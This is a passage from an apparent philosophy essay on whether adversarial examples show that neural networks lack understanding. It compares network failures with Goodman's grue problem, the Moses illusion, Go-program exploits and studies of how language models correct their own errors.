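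This leads him to an old problem about induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims imply different colors for emeralds after t. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped us to notice the similarities that helped our ancestors, and green is one of them. That gives us a practical reason to start with green, but it doesn't prove that other regularities will fail. Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow our inborn sense of similarity.

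A network doesn't share our evolutionary history, so it may start out treating different things as similar. Buckner proposes ways to tell which of the patterns it finds are real and which are artefacts. Researchers can trace which design choices produce a pattern. They can check whether different methods also find it, as sociologists do when they have no single survey they trust. They can also test whether intervening on the pattern changes anything else. If someone with a migraine sees an aura over a forest, a drug would remove the aura without changing the forest. But if adjusting a pattern in a protein let chemists produce a chosen fold, the pattern would be hard to dismiss.

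Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, in effect ran the second of these tests. They took robust and non-robust features from networks trained on labelled pictures and gave them to networks that learn without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They scored each result as a fraction of what the same method achieved with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.79 with every method, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.31. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This supports the artefact view, but not decisively, because training without labels does little to make a network keep a faint pattern whose main use is to tell labelled categories apart.

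In medical imaging, a network that relies mainly on robust features can be less accurate on ordinary pictures but more accurate on distorted ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-label experiment on pictures of tissue. The second network was right 59 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent for guessing, so the faint patterns exist there too. They then compared ordinary networks, which use every pattern, with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. On new pictures like those in training, the ordinary network scored 88.6 per cent and the adversarially trained one 76.1. On pictures the researchers had blurred, changed in contrast or otherwise distorted, the ordinary network averaged 24.9 per cent and the adversarially trained one 45.8.

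A learner is therefore right to rely on a faint pattern while the conditions that produced it last. It can't tell from the training pictures when those conditions will end, just as nobody can tell from the emeralds found so far whether all emeralds are green or grue. Evolution gave people a preference for features that persist when the light or distance changes. Adversarial training gives a network a crude version of the same preference, and Ilyas and colleagues describe it similarly. If that is the main difference between people and networks, the network has started with the wrong expectations about what will persist, which is a smaller fault than being unable to form concepts.

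### Moses and the ark

People can make strange mistakes about things they understand. When researchers ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this Moses illusion in 1981. They had told participants that some questions would contain errors, but more than half still missed this one. People easily notice the mistake if the name is Nixon, so the illusion works only when the false name is close in meaning to the true one.

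How often people answer "two" depends on how carefully they read. In a small experiment that Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz published in 2008, 88 per cent of those who saw the question in a clear typeface answered "two", compared with 53 per cent of those who saw it in a typeface that was hard to read.

Nobody infers that these readers don't understand the story. They have the knowledge but fail to use it, which is another example of the gap between competence and performance. The question also resembles an adversarial input in some ways, since most people miss one small substitution and give the same answer. The premise that being fooled shows a lack of understanding is therefore false as it stands.

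A defender of the argument can reply that mistaking Moses for Noah is understandable, while mistaking a cat for a deer because of invisible noise is not. Moses and Noah are both bearded figures from the Bible, and a reader who says "two" may just be answering the question she assumes the speaker meant. The reply has some force, especially for attacks that exploit bugs, but it judges similarity by human standards. The altered cat is close to a deer when judged by the faint patterns a network has learned, so a mistake that looks bizarre to us may be a small one by that measure.

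Almost anyone who makes the slip agrees at once when told "it was Noah" and can explain what went wrong. Erickson and Mattson found that a general warning works much less well. People don't reliably look for this kind of error, even though they can recognize it when they see it.

### When the mistake persists

A stronger version of the argument concerns what happens after the error. Someone who understands a subject can see her mistake when it is shown to her, and can usually avoid repeating it. A system that can't do this may have only a set of habits that normally work. The Go programs are the best evidence for this version, because they kept losing to new forms of a trick that a novice can grasp in a minute. A reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* compared the attempted repairs to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge.

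But a Go program can't take in an explanation, and most image networks can't express doubt. Their last step converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so they must favour some category even for a picture unlike anything in their training. Nicolas Papernot told Communications of the ACM that this step is useful in training but unsuitable for making predictions. He and Patrick McDaniel developed a check that compares an input with training examples at every layer of the network. An adversarial input tends to resemble several categories at once in the intermediate layers, and the system can then flag it for a second opinion. Other researchers have since found attacks on this check, and one of them says it also flags many correct answers as doubtful.

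Language models make a fairer test, because people can tell them what they got wrong. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui placed the same errors either in a user's message or in what appeared to be the model's own earlier text. On average, the 14 models he tested corrected 64.5 per cent fewer errors when the errors appeared to be their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3 per cent. Tsui suspects the cause is training text, which mostly contains finished answers and seldom shows people catching their own mistakes.

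The models left many errors uncorrected that they could recognize, which is the failure the stronger argument describes. But one word was enough to prompt most of the corrections, so the models already had what they needed to find the errors. In that respect they were like the readers who knew about Noah. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and Tsui's explanation implies that reasoning models, which are trained by rewarding correct final results, should do better.

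Accepting a correction proves little if a model accepts every correction. Such a model may abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones, so a good test has to include false corrections. Powdthavee's study of investment advice came close to such a test, because the clients in it argued against sound warnings. The models dropped those warnings less often than people did, so on that task, at least, they did not accept every objection.

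Showing that a correction lasts is harder. Most deployed models lose it when the conversation ends, unless someone stores it. People remember, but many of the employees who clicked on one fake email in the phishing tests later clicked on another. Anyone who makes lasting correction the test of understanding has to say how much the next trick may differ from the last, because people who understand the danger also fall for a trick that is different enough.
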